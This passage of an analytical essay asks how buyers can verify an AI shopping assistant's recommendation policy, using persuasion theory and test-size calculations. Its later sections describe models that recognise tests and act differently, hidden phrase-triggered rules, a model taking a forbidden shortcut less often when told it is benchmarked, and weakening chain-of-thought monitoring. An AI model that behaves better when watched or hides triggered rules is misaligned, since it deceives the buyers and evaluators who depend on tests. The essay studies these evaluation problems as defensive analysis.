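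Scrutiny can also discourage sellers from hiding a rule. Suppose a hidden rule brings the seller a gain whether or not it is discovered, and discovery causes a loss of L times that gain. Hiding the rule is then worthwhile only if d × L is less than 1, where d is the chance of discovery. The loss needed to deter the seller is about 1.7 times the gain if the chance of discovery is 58%, and about 4.5 times if it is 22.2%. A company with a valuable reputation might face a loss that large, but a seller that can close down and reopen under another name probably would not.

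Outsiders are much better at checking a specific claim than at searching for an unknown rule. In the work that produced the 13% and 42% success rates, Anthropic also built an agent that designs tests for a behaviour described to it. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Outsiders who have only a seller's weights must guess what might be wrong, but if the seller also states that the assistant recommends at most 40% of bad products, whatever the brand, they know what to test.

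## How much of the policy can be learned by running the model?

A buyer can check a claim such as "the assistant recommends at most 40% of bad products" without understanding the weights. The buyer collects products whose quality they already know, runs the downloaded assistant on the descriptions and counts how many it recommends. Only cost limits the number of trials, and the seller cannot see which products the buyer tries.

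### Learning a policy from past cases

*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who learns a policy by experience. The sender fixes the policy and always follows it, but never shows it to the receiver. In each round the receiver gets a message, acts and then finds out the true state. The receiver keeps a tally of states for each message, starting with one case, and treats each state's share of the tally as its posterior probability. If 11 of 20 recommended products turned out to be good, the receiver puts the chance that a recommended product is good at 55%.

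Let V be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver knows the policy, and Vₖ the payoff in round k when the receiver relies on the tally. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then

V − Vₖ ≤ Σₘ √(p(m)/k) · ν(m)/d(m)

The sum runs over all messages, and its terms have the following meanings.

- k is the round, and so roughly the number of past cases. Halving the bound takes four times as many cases.
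- p(m) is how often the policy sends message m. The square roots add up to more when there are many equally common messages, because the receiver then has fewer cases of each.
- ν(m) measures how uncertain the state remains after the message. It is the square root of the sum of y(1 − y), where y is the posterior for each state, and it is zero if the message reveals the state.
- d(m) is the distance from the true posterior to the nearest one at which the receiver would be indifferent between the best action and another. The smaller it is, the smaller the error that changes the receiver's action.

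With two states and a limit of 50%, as in the running example, ν/d simplifies to √(y(1 − y)) / |y − 0.5|, where y is the posterior probability that the product is good. "Not recommended" adds nothing to the bound, because the product is then certainly bad. After "recommended", ν/d depends only on how far y is above 0.5.

At the seller's best policy, q = 3/7, y is exactly 0.5, so the distance is zero and the bound is infinite. More data would not help the seller, because the buyer's estimate is about as likely to fall below 50% after a million cases as after a hundred. In simulations, Probine and colleagues found that policies designed for a fully informed receiver did poorly however many cases the receiver had seen.

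If the seller lowers the rate of recommending bad products to 35% and buyers know the policy, the posterior rises to 55% and the purchase rate falls from 60% to 54.5%. The bound on the loss from learning is then about 7.3/√k, where k is the number of cases. The bound falls below 5 percentage points after about 21,000 cases, but by direct calculation about 300 are enough to keep the loss itself below that level. The bound is this loose because it covers every persuasion problem, so it is better for comparing policies than for choosing a sample size.

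### How many tests does the buyer need?

A buyer who has downloaded the model can choose what to test. Suppose the buyer knows that 30% of products are good and that the assistant recommends all of them. Only the recommendation rate for bad products is uncertain, so the buyer tests only those. If the assistant recommends 35% of bad products, 100 tests give an estimate below 3/7 about 94% of the time. A buyer who instead tallied ordinary cases would need about 480 of them for similar reliability.

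However, an estimate below the limit is only weak evidence that the true rate is below it. An assistant that recommends 45% of bad products would also get an estimate below the limit in about 31% of such trials. A stricter buyer might follow recommendations only if an assistant with a rate of 3/7 or more would get a count that low at most 5% of the time. With 100 tests, the assistant could then make at most 34 recommendations, and one that recommends 35% of bad products would pass less than half of the time. The buyer would need to run about 410 tests for that assistant to pass 95% of the time.

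| Share of bad products recommended | Purchase rate if buyers know it | Tests for a 95% chance that the estimate is below 3/7 | Tests for a 95% chance of passing the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | About 35 | About 150 |
| 35% | 54.5% | About 100 | About 410 |
| 40% | 58% | About 800 | About 3,200 |
| 42% | 59.4% | About 9,000 | About 36,000 |
| 3/7, about 42.9% | 60% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

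These figures count each verdict as a yes or a no. A buyer who can read the exact probability of a single-token verdict can average the probabilities instead, which usually takes fewer tests. If an assistant gave every bad product a 35% chance, the buyer would learn that rate from one run.

A seller who expects buyers to test has a reason to be more truthful. Suppose each buyer runs the same number of tests on bad products, estimates how often the system recommends them, and follows its recommendations if the estimate is at most 3/7. The seller then weighs the gain from recommending bad products more often against the loss of buyers whose estimates come out above 3/7.

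| Tests per buyer | Seller's best rate for bad products | Purchase rate | Right decisions by buyers who follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 52% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 57% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 41.4% | 58.9% | 71% |
| Perfect knowledge | 42.9% | 60% | 70% |

Leaving aside the cost of testing, buyers do better with a rough estimate than with perfect knowledge, because the seller has to leave a margin for their errors. This holds only if buyers take their estimates at face value. A buyer who was already certain of the seller's rate would ignore the tests, and Bagwell's problem would return. But most followers in Huck and Müller's experiment did take a noisy signal at face value.

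A policy with more messages also takes more cases to learn. Probine and colleagues construct a family of problems with n equally likely states in which the best policy uses n equally common messages. The receiver needs at least on the order of n⁴ cases for the sender to come within 1/n of the best payoff. In a matching game where the leader has no private information, on the order of n³ log n cases are enough. The receiver in the persuasion problem has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each message, and each message appears in only about one case in n. Learning the policy of an assistant that awards one of ten grades is therefore likely to take many more tests than if the assistant only said yes or no.

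They also wrote software that searches for policies that are easy to learn. In one example, a planner sends alerts about incidents in a city to visitors who want to stay near the centre. The best policy for fully informed visitors used four alerts. The policy designed for visitors with 100 past cases used two, and it made their best destination stand out more clearly from the alternatives.

### When some recommendations bypass the policy

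The seller in these calculations always follows the policy. Zhang and Li analyse what a receiver can learn when the policy binds only with probability ρ. The receiver sees neither the policy nor whether it produced a particular message. Before the receiver acts, a trusted certifier publishes records that each pair a message with the true state.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the records show that 40% of bad products get a recommendation. The installed policy might recommend 25% of them while the seller, when free to choose, recommends all of them (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%). Or both rates might be 40%. No number of records can distinguish these explanations, but the buyer does not need to know which is right because, given the prior, the posterior after a recommendation depends only on how often good and bad products are recommended overall. It is 51.7% in both cases.

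In Zhang and Li's procedure, the buyer starts with a finite list of possible sellers and a probability for each, then uses the records to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A public test opens the communication channel only if following every possible recommendation would be the buyer's best choice, given the remaining uncertainty. Otherwise the buyer decides without advice. Zhang and Li prove that once the channel opens, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer follows the recommendations and the seller has no reason to depart from the behaviour in the records.

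The number of records this takes depends on how much the buyer already knows. Suppose the overall rate for bad products is 35%, and the buyer initially thinks 35% and 50% equally likely. About 920 records are then enough, by Zhang and Li's formula, for at least a 95% chance that the channel opens. A second formula, which does not use a list of possible sellers, requires about 17,500 records to estimate the posteriors accurately enough. Both figures are conservative, and both increase without limit as the rate approaches 3/7.

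The guarantee relies on an honest certifier. The seller must not be able to choose, alter or suppress records, because the records would then be one more message from an interested party. Zhang and Li note that if the seller could influence the records, the problem would require a different model, with its own analysis of the seller's incentives. The real seller must also be on the list of possible sellers.

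The arrangement must also be the same in the tests and in use. A buyer who tests downloaded weights and then uses the seller's website can easily break this condition, because the download always follows the published model and the website may not. If ρ is 0.8 and the seller recommends everything when free to choose, a buyer who measures a rate of 35% on the download will face a rate of 48% on the website (0.8 × 35% + 20%), which is above the limit.

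Records that match the website's actual recommendations with what the products turned out to be would avoid this problem. They would also reflect any prompts, filters or repeated runs, and how the seller selects the evidence, none of which a test of the weights can measure. But somebody independent has to collect them, and the seller must not change its behaviour afterwards.

### Rare rules and unrepresentative tests

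Random tests are a poor way to find a rare rule, such as one that the seller can trigger by adding a phrase to a description. If a rule applies to one input in 10,000, the chance of missing it in n random tests is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tests. If 100 tests don't reveal a rule, the buyer can be 95% confident only that it applies to less than about 3% of inputs.

Even then, the buyer may not recognise the rule. Suppose the assistant recommends 35% of bad products, plus any product whose description contains a certain phrase. In 30,000 tests on bad products, it will recommend about 10,500, and the few recommended because of the phrase will look like the rest.

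A buyer who suspects the right phrase needs very few tests. An assistant that ignored the phrase would recommend five bad products in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so five such recommendations for products whose descriptions contain the phrase would be strong evidence of a rule. Working out which phrase to suspect is the hard part, as the modest success rates in AuditBench show.

The products in the test may also differ from those the buyer wants to buy. Products of known quality tend to be older and more widely reviewed. If the assistant recommends 30% of well-known bad products and 50% of obscure bad ones, a test using only well-known products will give a misleading answer of 30%, however many products it includes.

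### Can a model recognise a test?

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks the condition that the policy be the same in tests and in use, and it can mislead a buyer even if it often fails to tell tests from real requests. Suppose a seller trains an assistant to recommend 35% of bad products when a request looks like a test and 50% otherwise. The assistant recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real requests for tests. The buyer will measure a rate of 38% (0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50%), but the rate in real use is 47% (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 50%). Running more tests would make the buyer's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

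Current models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked questions such as whether the requester seemed to know already what a good response would look like. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with the four open models between 0.78 and 0.81. Within each closed family, the newest model scored highest. Using different transcripts, a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

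These scores measure what models can do when asked. A model may also distinguish test prompts from real ones without being asked, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the two produced different internal activity in all six models it examined. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, unprompted, recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

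Evidence on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks that they were in a test had little effect on what they did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description moved the score in the opposite direction from a correct one.

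A newer model behaved very differently when simply told that it was being tested. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single artificial task.

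Anthropic's own figures support this for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers using interpretability tools judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The article criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

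These studies mostly concern agents doing long tasks, which contain many clues that the agent is being tested. A product assistant that reads one description has fewer clues, and the buyer can remove most of them by using the seller's own prompt and real product descriptions. Open weights allow another check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A buyer could compare the assistant's recommendation rates with and without such an adjustment, but the adjustment might itself affect the recommendations.

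### What written reasoning adds

If the assistant's written reasoning cites a product's brand in recommending it, the buyer learns of a possible rule from a single run and can then test it. But the reasoning for one recommendation does not show how often the assistant recommends bad products, and the model may favour a brand without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI's researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this partly to models' growing ability to reason without writing, and partly to later training, which can give models more control over what they write.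 Counting verdicts would still be useful, because it does not depend on the written reasoning being complete.

### Who pays for the tests?

Running the model may cost less than preparing the tests. The 410 tests in the earlier calculation require 410 products known to be bad, each with a realistic description. A buyer who follows the 35% assistant is right 75.5% of the time, compared with 70% for one who never buys, so testing can be worth at most 5.5% of the value of a right decision. If a right decision is worth $100, the buyer should spend no more than $5.50, or about 1.3 cents per test. Ten thousand such buyers could together spend up to $55,000, or about $134 per test. But once anyone publishes the results, everyone can use them, so each buyer would rather wait for somebody else to pay.

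The seller has a stronger reason to pay for testing, since buyers who cannot learn the policy buy nothing and buyers who trust the 35% assistant buy 54.5% of the time. But the seller might publish only favourable results. Suppose a seller with a 45% assistant hires five laboratories to run 100 tests each. The chance that at least one reports a rate below 3/7 is about 84%, compared with 31% for a single laboratory. Buyers would need to know how many laboratories the seller had hired. They could find this in a public register of planned tests, like those used for clinical trials.

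Organisations that test models for their own reasons can also supply results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and found that none met its standard for an employee. Other employers can read the result for free, but they must judge how closely their own tasks resemble Epoch's.

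The same caution applies to a buyer who relies on someone else's test of the assistant. The tester must have used the same weights, prompt and settings as the system that will advise the buyer, on products like those the buyer is considering. The tester should also report separate recommendation rates for good and bad products, because a pass or fail result applies only to buyers with the same limit. If only 20% of the products a buyer sees are good, the buyer should follow recommendations only if the assistant recommends at most 25% of bad ones. The assistant that recommends 35% of bad products would mislead this buyer, even though it passes for buyers who see 30% good products.

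Buyers who never check the results can benefit too, for the same reason as buyers who never read the policy. Once 45.5% of buyers check the results, the 35% assistant is at least as profitable as one that recommends everything. This protection disappears if the seller can identify the buyers who check and give everyone else a different assistant.
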